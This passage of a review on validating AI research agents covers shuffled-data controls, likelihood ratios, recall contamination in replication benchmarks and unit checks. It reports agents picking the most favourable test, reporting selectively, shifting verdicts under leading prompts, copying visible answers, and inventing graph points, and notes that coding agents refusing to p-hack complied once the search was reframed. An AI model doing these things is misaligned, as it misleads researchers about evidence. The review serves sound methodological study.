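Rewolinski and colleagues read the runs in which the agent had answered "Yes" on shuffled data and found two main causes. One was that the agent misunderstood statistical significance. For example, it tested whether having children was linked to fewer affairs, obtained p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, wrote that the data supported the link, and answered 80. The instructions had told it to answer "No" when the evidence was not significant.

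In other cases, the agent tried several tests and relied on the most favourable. On the shuffled data about children's reliance on others, age had no significant effect in either of the agent's models, and culture had none in the first. In the second model, the smallest p-value for any site was about 0.006, and the agent answered 70, citing "meaningful cross-cultural differences".

The agent's own judgment was a poor substitute for these checks. The researchers had a second copy of the model review each analysis and estimate how many of 100 repetitions would give a higher answer. These estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual results for the real data and 0.18 for the shuffled data, where a warning would have been most useful. Most estimates fell between 30 and 70.

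An agent can pass both checks and still reach a wrong conclusion, because shuffling every column separately also removes confounding. Suppose referees in one league show more red cards, and that league has more dark-skinned players. An agent that ignored the league would find a link between skin tone and red cards in the real data and none in the shuffled data. Shuffling skin tone only among players in the same league would expose the mistake, because the agent would still find the link.

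Shuffling columns can also produce impossible rows, such as a 22-year-old who has been married for 15 years, and an agent might notice that something is wrong. Rewolinski and colleagues suggest that future work try shuffles that preserve more of the data's structure. Their default shuffle is also an easy test. When they replaced it with simulated data in which the predictors explained 1% of the variation, the red-card and mortgage questions no longer passed, because the agent tended to answer "Yes" to this tiny effect too.

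### Shuffled names and false explanations

Even when an agent finds a real pattern, its explanation may come from the column names instead of the numbers. Rezaei and Krishnan (2026) tested this in *From Residuals to Reasons*. In their system, language models examine the cases that a simple statistical model predicts badly, then write a formula to correct the model's predictions and explain the formula. One task was to predict a test-tube reaction's protein yield from the amounts of its ingredients.

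The table shows R², here the share of the variation in unseen data that the predictions explain.

| Version of the task | R² before correction | R² after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ingredient names | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Generic names | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Ingredient names swapped around | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Protein yields shuffled | −0.01 | 0.01 |

On the shuffled yields, the system correctly found almost nothing to predict. A researcher who ran only that control would have had no reason to doubt its explanations. But when the ingredient names were swapped, it gave false biochemical explanations in three of five runs. In one, it described a synergy between NAD and spermidine, although the columns with those names held the amounts of folinic acid and HEPES. It had also singled out NAD and spermidine when the names were correct.

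Two people without specialist training judged 80 of 100 explanations from the swapped data inconsistent with the true ingredients, while three language models flagged between 55 and 69. Some of the 80 may have been false alarms, because only three of the original five runs contained a false explanation.

Changing the instructions to let the system decline if it saw no pattern did help on shuffled yields. It declined in four of five runs and produced no usable formula in the fifth. It never declined on the real data.

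### Selective reporting by agents

An agent can also calculate everything correctly but report only the results that suit the user. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, gave two coding agents data from published studies that had found little or no effect. Both agents refused direct requests to search for a significant result, but carried out the same search when the prompt described it as a way to report uncertainty.

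An AI system can run such a search without being asked. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research for four faults, including choosing which result to report after seeing the test scores. They could detect faults far better from the code and the logs of the whole process than from the finished paper, because the paper doesn't list the results that the system left out.

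The wording of the question matters too, although the evidence is mixed. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post on coding agents, describes an experiment in which wording that favoured a hypothesis raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%. The agents ran the same statistical analysis but chose different results to report. Rewolinski and colleagues saw no such swing when they told their agent what they believed. The differences between their five kinds of change, two of which were leading statements, explained only about 2.5% of the variation in the agent's answers. Their instructions to the agent on statistical significance may have helped prevent a swing.

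### How much a positive result is worth

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, give a general reason for running an analysis on null data. They argue that the strength of a convincing result depends on a likelihood ratio:

Λ = P(convincing result | effect present) / P(convincing result | effect absent)

Multiplying the prior odds that the effect exists by Λ gives the odds after seeing the result. A known-positive case helps to estimate the numerator of Λ, the probability of the result if the effect exists. Null data helps to estimate the denominator, the probability of the same result if it doesn't. If an agent produces an equally convincing report either way, Λ is 1 and the report provides no evidence that the effect exists.

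One example is software that reconstructs what a person is looking at from brain activity. Suppose 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90% of those that contain almost no information from the brain. The ratio of these two rates, Λ, is only 1.06. If each reconstruction is instead used to pick the true image out of 100 candidates, genuine ones might succeed 90% of the time and empty ones 1% of the time, which gives a Λ of 90.

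Reporting only the best of many analyses can greatly weaken this evidence. Suppose one analysis gives a convincing result 90% of the time when the effect is present and 2% of the time when it is absent, so the likelihood ratio Λ is 45. If an agent tries 20 independent analyses and reports the best, the chance of a convincing result from null data rises to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, and Λ falls to at most 3. A hypothesis that started with a 20% chance of being true would have a 92% chance after a convincing result from the single analysis, but only about 40% after one from the search.

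The null run must therefore include every selection step. A researcher who saves the agent's final script and runs it on shuffled data will measure the 2%, because the script contains only the winning analysis. To measure the 33%, the researcher has to give the agent the shuffled data and let it search again. If the researcher also runs the agent five times and keeps the best report, the null test must also use the best of five runs.

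Kamitani and Shirakawa also argue that generative AI tends to drive Λ towards 1 because its training rewards plausible output. The results from GPT-5.2-Codex don't support this in general. Its average answers on shuffled data were between 7 and 32, so it usually detected that there was nothing to find. Liu's simulated investment returns fit the argument better, since Claude Opus 5.5's claims of success had a Λ of only 2.2 (74% divided by 34%).

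Liu found that stricter instructions can reduce false positives but can also make an agent miss real effects. Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge this trade-off and recommend maximizing Λ instead of just minimizing its denominator.

The denominator also depends on what "absent" means. Shuffled data represent a world with no association, but a confounded study or a leak of the answers into the training data can also produce a convincing false result. Confounding and leakage each need their own null test. There is often no definite number of analyses to put into the formula, because 20 variants of one regression are far from independent. Running the complete procedure on null data avoids the need for this count.

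However, a precise estimate takes many null runs. If none of 100 null runs produces a convincing result, the true rate of such results could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Even if the agent always detects a real effect when there is one, those 100 runs can't establish that Λ is more than about 34.

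## Reproducing published results when the model may remember them

Published papers supply known answers without a simulator or a planted signal. The researcher gives an agent a paper's data and methods, hides its results, and compares the agent's numbers with the published ones. The main weakness of this test is that the paper may have been in the model's training data.

Suppose the lake's published warming rate is 0.30 °C per decade, and the agent also reports 0.30. The agent may have computed the figure correctly, remembered it, or tried several ways of handling the winters with missing data and happened to keep the one the paper used. If it reports 0.54 instead, it may have made a mistake, the paper may not explain how its authors handled those winters, or the published figure may be wrong. Different tests help distinguish these explanations.

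| Outcome | Possible explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Correct computation | Change the data and see whether the answer changes as it should |
| Match | Recall | Ask for the answer without data or tools |
| Match | Luck | Run every reasonable variant and count the matches |
| Mismatch | Agent error | Compare intermediate results, such as the number of rows used |
| Mismatch | Underspecified method | See whether another reasonable variant matches |
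| Mismatch | Wrong paper | Go back to the original measurements |

### ReplicationBench

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) contains 111 tasks based on 20 astrophysics papers, most of them written by an author of the paper they are based on. One of the easiest is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions (the answer is 864,268). The hardest would take an expert several weeks. The agent receives the data and the text of the paper, with the figures removed and the relevant results blanked out, and has up to six hours. An answer counts as correct if every number in it falls within a tolerance that the paper's authors chose.

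Ye and colleagues tested seven models from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. They also ran two tests for cheating. In one, they took away the tools for running code and made the models guess every answer. In the other, they left the results in the paper but still told the models not to copy them.

| Model | Ordinary score | Guesses without tools | Results left in |
|---|---|---|---|
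| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 22% | 5.0% | 19% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 19% | 5.4% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 1.8% | 16% |
| o3 | 16% | 8.3% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 6.0% | 22% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 8.0% | 23% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that memorization is not a concern, because the models guessed fewer than 9% of the answers correctly. That is reasonable for GPT-5, which scored about a tenth as much by guessing as it did with its tools. But o3 and o4-mini scored more than half as much by guessing as they did with their tools. Some of those guesses may have been lucky or based on clues in the rest of the paper. However, an agent that runs code can also use what it remembers, for example to choose which of two results to keep. Ye and colleagues warn that the guessing rate is not a strict upper limit on contamination.

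The paper also reports that certain agents gained 15 to 20 points or more when the results were visible, but in its table only Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained that much (27 points). Three models gained 7 to 9 points and three scored slightly lower. The scores with visible results come from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Agents often copied the answer after several failed attempts at the calculation, so removing it is more reliable than telling them not to look at it.

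The comparison with published numbers also exposed silent errors. One paper studied winds in galaxies by splitting the light from gas into a narrow and a broad component. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made this split in the first task, but in a later task it fitted only one component, recorded that there was no broad one, and then mixed properties of the two in its final calculation. One of the paper's authors traced the error through the agent's code, but Ye and colleagues note that such mistakes may not be obvious to non-experts.

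### A recall test in the social sciences

Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 a claim and a data set from each of 180 published studies, with five attempts at each. They converted every result to Cohen's *d*, which for two groups is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation. Among the 169 studies with a usable estimate, Claude's average estimate was within 0.05 of the published effect in 24%, and Claude reached the published conclusion in 80%.

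The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because an agent that always chose "same conclusion as original study", one of the three options, would have scored 100%. The study included no claims known to be false as negative controls.

To test for recall, the researchers gave the model only the paper's reference and the claim, and asked for the main statistic. They would flag a paper if the recalled effect fell within 0.05 of the published one. The model labeled 14 of the 180 papers as known, but none of its recalled effects came within even 0.20 of the published ones, so the researchers had no papers to flag or exclude. In a separate check, they repeated the analysis without ten papers they had used to develop their method, which lowered both success rates by one percentage point.

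This recall test was more lenient than the one in *ReplicationBench*, which required a guess every time. The prompt here told the model not to guess and allowed it to answer "unknown". A model might remember a result too vaguely to state the number but well enough to favour one analysis over another. Holtdirk and colleagues acknowledge that earlier exposure could help a model interpret the question or write suitable code.

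A different comparison gives better evidence against copying. In the main test, the agent could read the whole paper. When the researchers supplied only the abstract, the share of effects within 0.05 barely changed, from 24% to 22%. If the agent had often copied the published statistics, the share should have fallen further without the full text.

Mismatches are also hard to interpret. For some studies, the original data were unavailable, so the agent used data from a later repeat of the study, which made an exact match unlikely. Human researchers often miss the published number too. In 82 studies that both they and the agent reanalysed, the researchers came within 0.05 of the published effect 28% of the time and the agent 40%. This doesn't show that the agent was more accurate, because it was told to follow the paper's methods, while the researchers were free to choose their own.

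### Twelve answers from one data set

An incomplete description of the methods can produce a mismatch even if nobody makes a mistake. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) used agents to reproduce 14 astronomy studies, 13 of them from the journal *Nature*. In 11 of those 13, an ambiguity left no single way to reproduce the result.

The article *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes one case in which the team chose 12 variants of an analysis in advance. The variants combined different ways of selecting objects, excluding parts of the sky and correcting parallaxes (the small apparent shifts in stars' positions that astronomers use to calculate their distances). They gave values from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs for the same length scale (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years).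 Only one variant matched the published value of about 2.70 kiloparsecs.

The results matched the paper's only when the agents added 0.02 milliarcseconds to the parallaxes. Distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by the parallax in milliarcseconds, so a star with a measured parallax of 0.20 appears to be 5.0 kiloparsecs away. The correction raises its parallax to 0.22 and reduces its distance to about 4.5 kiloparsecs. The paper mentioned this correction, but the agents didn't recognize its importance until they saw its effect on the results. An expert might therefore blame the agents for the mismatch, while a newcomer to the field might blame the paper.

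An agent can match the published value by luck. If it picked one of the 12 variants at random, it would match 8% of the time. If a researcher ran that agent five times and kept the closest result, the chance of a match would rise to 1 − (11/12)⁵, or 35%. Wang's team ran all 12 variants before looking for a match, so the published value couldn't influence when they stopped.

### Hiding or changing the answer

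Masking removes the published answer from the paper. For *ReplicationBench*, a language model copied each paper with the relevant numbers blanked out, and another search checked for any that remained. This cost less than $5 per paper. Masking prevents direct copying, but the model being tested may still remember the answer, so Ye and colleagues also needed the guessing test.

Recent papers offer more protection against recall, because the model is less likely to have seen them. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes a test in which SAI Labs' agents extracted claims from papers from a 2026 machine-learning conference and reran the experiments where they could. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34, and more than 80% of the claims in eight. The low success rate could reflect weak agents,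 incomplete descriptions or false claims, and the counts alone can't distinguish between these causes.

A recent paper can become unsuitable as a test over time, because the next model may have trained on it. A preprint or conference talk may also have revealed the result long before publication. An unpublished data set stays useful longer if its owner keeps the answer secret, though each use gives the agent's developers another chance to see the data.

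A researcher can also change a published data set so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. In the lake example, subtracting a warming trend of 0.10 °C per decade from the temperatures changes the correct slope from 0.30 to 0.20. An agent that reports 0.20 probably used the data, while one that reports 0.30 probably recalled the published answer. An agent that reports any other number probably made a mistake or chose a different method.

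In a more complicated analysis, the researcher would need to run the original code on the altered data to find the new answer. This would be fairly easy for the extra set of tasks that Ye and colleagues built from 11 papers whose results a program can regenerate. They didn't alter the data, however, so their scores don't show how agents would cope with altered versions. Any fault in the original code would also affect the new answer, so the researcher should check the code first.

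### Laws that nobody has published

An invented law goes further, because the correct answer has never appeared in any paper. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, built such a test from 118 scientific problems:

1. Take a published equation, such as one that predicts how strongly the ground shakes during an earthquake.
2. Change its structure in a scientifically plausible way, for example by adding a term for the energy that seismic waves lose as they travel.
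3. Fit the new equation to real measurements, and build a simulator that adds realistic noise to its predictions.
4. Let the agent choose inputs, see the simulator's outputs and propose an equation.
5. Check whether the proposal contains the published form, the added terms or both.

The team also measured how well 14 models remembered the published equations. They told each model only what the input and output variables were, and asked it for the equation five times. An equation counted as recalled if the model gave the right form at least three times. Eleven of the equations were recalled by all 14 models, 46 by none, and the other 61 by some.

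The agents recovered at least the basic form of the published equation in 92% of attempts when every model remembered it, and in 61% when none did. They recovered the complete invented law 12% to 13% of the time, whether or not the models remembered the original. In one problem, based on the Beer–Lambert law for how much light a substance absorbs, all 14 models found the published form but none found the complete invented law.

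A researcher who scored only the published form would therefore overestimate an agent's ability to discover something new. Memory may not explain all of the drop from 92% to 61%, since famous equations may also be simpler. No model had passed the recall test on the problems behind the 61%, so the agents may have worked out many of those equations from the simulated data, perhaps with help from partial memories, rather than merely reciting them.

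Models differed widely around the average of 12% to 13%. GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42% of all problems and in 39% of those whose published equation no model remembered, while GPT-4o-mini never recovered one. A language model judged these answers, but on a sample that five experts also checked, it agreed with the experts' majority verdict about as well as they agreed with one another.

In a separate test on real data, the researchers checked whether the agents could predict unseen measurements better than the published equations. The agents succeeded in 12% of the problems whose equations every model remembered, compared with 36% of the problems whose equations no model remembered. Memory may have led the agents to settle for the familiar equation, but well-known laws may also be harder to improve.

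### When the published answer is wrong

All these comparisons treat the published answer as correct, apart from any deliberate changes. But papers and reference tables contain errors, as do truth sets in genomics, so an agent can lose marks for a correct answer or gain them for repeating a mistake.

Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, describe an agent that repeated a mistake. They asked Claude Code to add a published model to TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used as fusion fuel, moves through materials. Radiation creates defects that trap tritium. Heating repairs the defects and releases it. The agent left this release out of its equation for the trapped tritium, as the paper had done. (Bhave and colleagues call the gap an omission in one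 passage and an ambiguity in another.)

The missing term was −*kC*, where *C* is the concentration of trapped tritium and *k* is the rate at which repair releases it. If repair released 10% of the remaining tritium every hour, about 35% would still be trapped after ten hours (0.9¹⁰). Without the term, all of it would still be trapped, assuming it had no other way to escape. The agent's program therefore overestimated the trapped tritium and miscalculated the effect of heating.

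Human review and further testing found the error, which automated checks alone had not. Comparing the agent's equation with the paper's would not have revealed it because both had the same gap. Measurements of tritium release are a better reference because they don't depend on the paper's equation.

The measurements used for comparison also need checking. For a second TMAP8 test, Bhave and colleagues asked an agent based on a different model to read data points from a published graph. It captured some complicated trends but ignored some points and made up others, without expressing any doubt. The researchers eventually read the graph by hand. Otherwise, they would have compared their simulation with partly invented measurements.

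When a model's output differs from a reference value, the error is sometimes in the reference. Qazinform reports that Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, was using an AI model to predict boiling points. The predictions repeatedly differed from the values in a widely used reference database that dates back more than 75 years. Pios first assumed that the model was wrong, but he checked the original papers and found that the errors were in the database. Some inaccurate measurements had passed from century-old studies into modern reference works.

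Earlier models had exposed similar problems. *Materials data validation and imputation with an artificial neural network* (2018) reports that a database listed the melting point of wrought iron as 1,973 kelvin. The neural network predicted 1,760, and a primary source gave 1,808. For a nickel alloy, the database listed 1,419 and the network predicted 1,661, while the primary source gave a range of 1,724 to 1,784. The network's predictions correctly indicated that both entries were wrong, but they were not accurate enough to replace them.

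A reference value can also describe the wrong substance. *Predicting Aqueous Solubility of Organic Molecules Using Deep Learning Models* (2021) traced one large prediction error to a measurement of the molecule's decomposition product. For another molecule, the literature contained two solubility values that differed more than a thousandfold, with base-10 logarithms of −1.44 and −4.54. The database used the first, but the model's prediction was closer to the second.

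A large disagreement between a model and a table is a reason to look up the original measurement, as Pios did, but these cases don't justify trusting the model whenever it contradicts a table. Qazinform doesn't say how often Pios's model was wrong and the table right, and it reports researchers' warnings that AI systems also flag accurate results as errors.

Researchers can test for recall using a published answer that has been confirmed to be wrong. An agent that computes the result from sound raw data should get the corrected value. If it reports the published value instead, and nothing in its calculation explains the match, it has probably remembered or copied the answer.

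## Checks on units and orders of magnitude

Many analyses have no published answer to compare with. A researcher can still check whether the result has the right units and a possible order of magnitude, because every correct answer has both.

### Rules for combining units

A physical quantity has a dimension, such as length or time, and a unit, such as metres or seconds. Dimensional analysis works out the dimension of a result from the dimensions of its inputs. A program can enforce its rules:

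- Addition, subtraction and comparison require the same dimension on both sides. Metres plus seconds has no meaning.
- Multiplication adds the exponents of the units, and division subtracts them. Metres divided by seconds gives m s⁻¹.
- Raising to a power multiplies the exponents, and a square root halves them. The square root of 25 m² is 5 m.
- Logarithms, exponentials and sines accept only pure numbers.

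The last rule exists because the logarithm of a measurement depends on its unit. The base-10 logarithm of a one-kilometre distance is 0 in kilometres but 3 in metres. Analysts therefore divide by a reference amount first, often without noticing. The fitted line for the ERCC spike-ins used concentrations in attomoles per microlitre. In zeptomoles per microlitre, a unit a thousand times smaller, its slope would still be 1.00, but its intercept would fall from 0.48 to −2.52. An agent that compared intercepts from two laboratories using different units would find a false difference in sensitivity.

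Suppose the lake covers 50 square kilometres and its top 10 metres warmed by 0.60 °C over the two decades. The heat it gained is the product of the water's density, its specific heat (the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree), the area, the depth and the warming. The units are:

kg m⁻³ × J kg⁻¹ K⁻¹ × m² × m × K = J

All the units cancel except joules, the unit of energy. If an agent left out the depth, the result would be in joules per metre, which can't be an amount of heat.

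Pint, a Python library, does this bookkeeping automatically:

```python
import pint
u = pint.UnitRegistry()

density = 1000 * u.kg / u.m**3
specific_heat = 4186 * u.J / (u.kg * u.K)
area = 50 * u.km**2
depth = 10 * u.m
warming = 0.60 * u.K

heat = density * specific_heat * area * depth * warming
print(heat.to(u.J))
```

The last line converts the result to joules and prints about 1.26 × 10¹⁵. Pint also converts the square kilometres to square metres. If the depth were left out, the program would stop with an error instead of printing a wrong number. astropy.units for Python and Unitful.jl for Julia work in much the same way.

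Temperatures need extra care because the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales have different zeros. A warming of 0.54 °F is a warming of 0.30 °C, but a thermometer reading of 0.54 °F is −17.5 °C. Pint has separate units for differences and readings, and the agent has to choose the right one.

### Checking code without running it

Unit libraries check only the quantities that a programmer has given units. A static checker reads existing code without running it and infers the units. Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum built one for robot software, described in *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations* (2017). Robot programs share libraries with documented units, and the team took three or four days to list the units of 246 quantities from them. The checker follows these units through each program and reports any step that uses them inconsistently.

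A unit checker scanned 213 robot systems, with 934,124 lines of code, in 108 minutes. When all the units involved were known, 40 of its 46 reports were correct, though 33 of those 40 concerned variables with more than one unit, which may be untidy code rather than a wrong result. When some units had to be guessed, only 64 of 171 reports were correct. The number of errors the checker missed is unknown. In one program, it found a distance formula that added metres to square metres, which the developers fixed immediately.

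Many checkers consider only the dimension, so they allow a program to subtract metres from centimetres. *SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes drone software that did this and could therefore fail to recognize an approaching obstacle. The checker presented in the paper also tracks the size of each unit. It infers some units from a simulated flight. For example, a variable that always stays close to the simulated altitude in metres probably holds metres. The checker found five of six known bugs, as well as 14 previously unknown bugs in two popular drone programs. An older checker called Phys found none of those 14. In five randomly chosen files, however, 12 of the new checker's 32 reports (38%) were false alarms.

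Some code breaks unit rules on purpose. In *Is it a Bug?*, Canelas, Tabor and colleagues examined 180 mismatches reported by Phys and found that only a minority were ordinary programming mistakes. For example, the standard steering code for a two-wheeled robot combines forward speed with turning rate, although their units differ.

Scientific code also needs someone who knows the field to supply the missing units. *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024) applied a checker to part of a widely used weather model. The team added 28 unit labels to a 693-line file and found several inconsistencies in one equation, which came from an undocumented unit conversion rather than a bug.

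### The Mars Climate Orbiter

Units can easily get mixed up when one program writes a number to a file and another reads it. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter this way in September 1999, according to its *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999). A program on the ground calculated the push from small thruster firings and wrote it to a file for the navigators in pound-force seconds, although the documentation required newton-seconds. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' software underestimated every push by that factor. Both units have the same dimension, so checking dimensions alone would not have found the error.

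The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected, and the small errors added up over nine months. The navigators had planned a first pass 226 kilometres above Mars. In the final week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 kilometres. The spacecraft could survive a pass at 80 kilometres, but a later calculation using corrected figures for the thruster firings put the altitude at 57 kilometres.

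The navigators had warnings of the error. They calculated the spacecraft's path in three ways, and the method that used only Doppler data (a measure of the spacecraft's speed) consistently put it closer to Mars than the other two did, but nobody resolved the disagreement. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, the laboratory's director blamed "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error".

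A known-answer check could have exposed the mistake before launch. If engineers had run a firing of 10 newton-seconds through both programs, the navigators' software would have read it as 2.25 newton-seconds.

An AI agent creates the same kind of boundary whenever it saves a table and reads it back in another script. Putting the unit in the column name, such as "water_temp_degC", helps only if the second script checks it. Even a documented format can be confusing. The message format that many drones use gives distances in metres in more than 450 fields and in centimetres in 35 others. Of the 14 bugs that Taylor and colleagues found, 12 involved these messages.

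### Errors that have the right units

A result can have the right dimension and still be wrong.

| Mistake | Why the dimensions match | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the ½ out of ½*mv*² | Pure numbers have no unit | Energy is twice too large |
| Adding a heat loss instead of subtracting it | Both terms are in joules | Cooling can look like warming |
| Reporting a torque as an energy | A newton-metre has the same dimension as a joule | The number describes the wrong thing |
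| Reading hertz as radians per second | Both reduce to s⁻¹ | Rotation is 6.28 times too slow |
| Labelling a Fahrenheit change as Celsius | The program relies on the label | Warming is 1.8 times too large |

Extra rules can close some of these gaps. Ore and colleagues' checker ignores radians in multiplication but reports an error if a program adds them to a different unit. *A Discipline of Programming with Quantities* (2022) proposes checking the name of a quantity as well as its dimension, which would distinguish torque from energy. Wrong signs and factors need a different kind of check. Language models make such mistakes. *Using Large Language Models for Solving Thermodynamic Problems* (2025) lists inconsistent signs and wrong equations among the main types of error it found, though the models it tested are now old.

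A wrong label can also cause a false alarm. In an example from *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), a man spends $500 in May and $60 less in June. The program labelled the 60 as a count instead of dollars, so the unit check rejected the subtraction even though the answer, 440, was correct.

### Order-of-magnitude estimates

An order-of-magnitude estimate tests whether a result is roughly the right size. Suppose an agent calculates the lake's heat gain from thousands of temperature profiles. The researcher can estimate the gain from the lake's area, the depth of the warmed layer and the average warming, which gives 1.26 × 10¹⁵ joules as before. The values for area, depth and warming should come from a map and earlier surveys rather than from the agent's files.

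The estimate also needs an uncertainty factor. If the researcher knows the area to within a factor of 1.1, the depth to within 2 and the warming to within 1.5, and the errors are independent, the combined factor *F* is given by

ln *F* = √[(ln 1.1)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)²]

This makes *F* about 2.2, so the agent's answer should lie between roughly 0.6 × 10¹⁵ and 2.8 × 10¹⁵ joules. An agent that took a square kilometre to be 1,000 square metres instead of a million would report about 1.3 × 10¹², far outside the range. But an agent that mistook Fahrenheit for Celsius would report 2.3 × 10¹⁵ and pass.

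Such estimates are best at catching enormous errors, like the CMBAgent curves that were wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

### The black-plastic error

A study of flame retardants in black plastic household items contained a mistake that anyone could have found by multiplying two numbers. It estimated that people who cooked with contaminated utensils took in 34,700 nanograms a day of a flame retardant called BDE-209. It compared this with the US reference dose, 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day. For an adult weighing 60 kilograms, the dose is

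60 kg × 7,000 ng kg⁻¹ day⁻¹ = 420,000 ng day⁻¹

The paper gave the reference dose as 42,000, a figure that Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024) corrected in *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'*. The estimated intake was about 8% of the reference dose, not 83%.

The units were right in both versions, so dimensional analysis would not have caught the error. Mental arithmetic would have caught it, since six times seven is 42 and the inputs contribute four zeros, giving 420,000. Both inputs were exact, so there was no reason to tolerate any difference. A check that allowed answers within a factor of ten might have accepted the wrong answer, which was off by exactly that factor.

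The intake estimate was also wrong. In a second corrigendum, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025) explained that they had misinterpreted a formula and that the estimate should have been 7,900 nanograms a day, 4.4 times lower than first reported and about 2% of the reference dose. They say their main finding, that recycled plastic can contaminate household products, is unchanged.

An earlier independent study, *Brominated flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils*, estimated a median exposure of 60 nanograms a day from cooking, for all the flame retardants it measured. The figure of 34,700 is nearly 600 times higher, which should have prompted a second look at the formula. But even the corrected figure is about 130 times higher than the earlier estimate. The later team had focused its tests on products likely to contain flame retardants and calculated a worst case, so a large difference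 did not by itself prove an error.

### Choosing the width of the band

A tenfold band runs from a tenth of the estimate to ten times the estimate. If the estimate is exactly right, a result that is twice the true value falls well inside the band. The band would exclude that result as too high only if the estimate were less than a fifth of the true value.

The next table gives the chance that a band flags a result, assuming that the estimate's error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and that the band contains 95% of correct results. For a tenfold band, the error's standard deviation is 1/1.96, or 0.51, in base-10 logarithms, while doubling the result shifts its logarithm by only 0.30.

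| Error in the result | Tenfold band | Threefold band | 1.5-fold band |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 times too large | 9% | 24% | 92% |
| 4.4 times too large | 24% | 75% | Over 99% |
| 10 times too large | 50% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 100 times too large | 98% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A tenfold band will therefore rarely catch an error of a factor of two, and it would usually miss one the size of the Mars Climate Orbiter's. Using a narrower band requires a more accurate estimate, because a narrow band around a poor estimate will flag many correct results.

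### Hard bounds and impossible averages

Some limits don't have to be estimated. A probability lies between 0 and 1, an engine can't produce more energy than it receives, and nothing travels through space faster than light. Liquid water in a lake doesn't get much colder than 0 °C, so a "water temperature" of −15 °C suggests that the agent chose the air-temperature column.

A bound applies only to the quantity it describes. A heat pump can deliver three units of heat for each unit of electricity, because it moves heat from outdoors instead of making it. A jet of gas moving toward us at 99% of the speed of light, 10 degrees off our line of sight, appears to cross the sky at almost seven times the speed of light. The jet nearly keeps pace with its own light, so light it emitted years apart can reach us only months apart.

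Noise can also push a measurement outside the range of possible values. Suppose a pollutant is absent and the instrument's error has a standard deviation of one unit. About half of the readings will be negative. If an agent deletes them as impossible, the average of the rest will be about 0.8 units, and the agent will report a pollutant that isn't there.

The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) finds averages that are arithmetically impossible. If 25 people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04, so it can be 3.44 or 3.48 but not 3.46. GRIM would catch the error if an agent dropped one person's rating without reporting it, averaged the other 24 to get 3.46 (83/24), and still gave the sample size as 25.

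With 25 people, only a quarter of two-decimal averages are possible, so a randomly wrong average has about a 75% chance of failing the GRIM test. With 100 or more people, every two-decimal average is possible and the test cannot detect any errors. In a student thesis, Pleunes automated GRIM by having AI extract the numbers from published papers. An extraction error could make a sound average look impossible, so someone should check any flagged value against the paper.

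### How often language models get units wrong

Estimates of how often models make unit and scale errors vary widely, partly because studies define these errors differently. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026) tested models on university science problems and classified 35.7% of errors as mismatches of scale, meaning the answer was off by a factor of more than 100. It attributes these to mistakes with units and exponents, though a wrong equation can produce an error just as large. *CMPhysBench* (2025), which covers condensed matter physics, classified errors by cause and found that unit errors made up less than 2%. Wrong concepts and faulty mathematics were much more common.

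*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) reports that one model from Mistral was right 69.9% of the time on problems that required a unit conversion. Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. The test used only four kinds of conversion problem, so the error rate may not apply elsewhere. Still, the pattern suggests that a good estimate would catch many such mistakes.

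The same paper shows that errors can also come from the program that reads the answers. When the models had to use scientific notation, strict scoring marked only 34.7% of one small Qwen model's answers correct. The figure was 98.5% when the scoring allowed for differences in format.

Models don't always notice existing unit errors. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted wrong conversions in models' step-by-step reasoning. Mathematical errors often led the models to recheck their work, but unit errors frequently carried through to the answer without comment. The planted errors had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large, while GPT-4o-mini based a final answer on one of them. The paper advises caution about these results because many questions didn't specify a unit for the answer.

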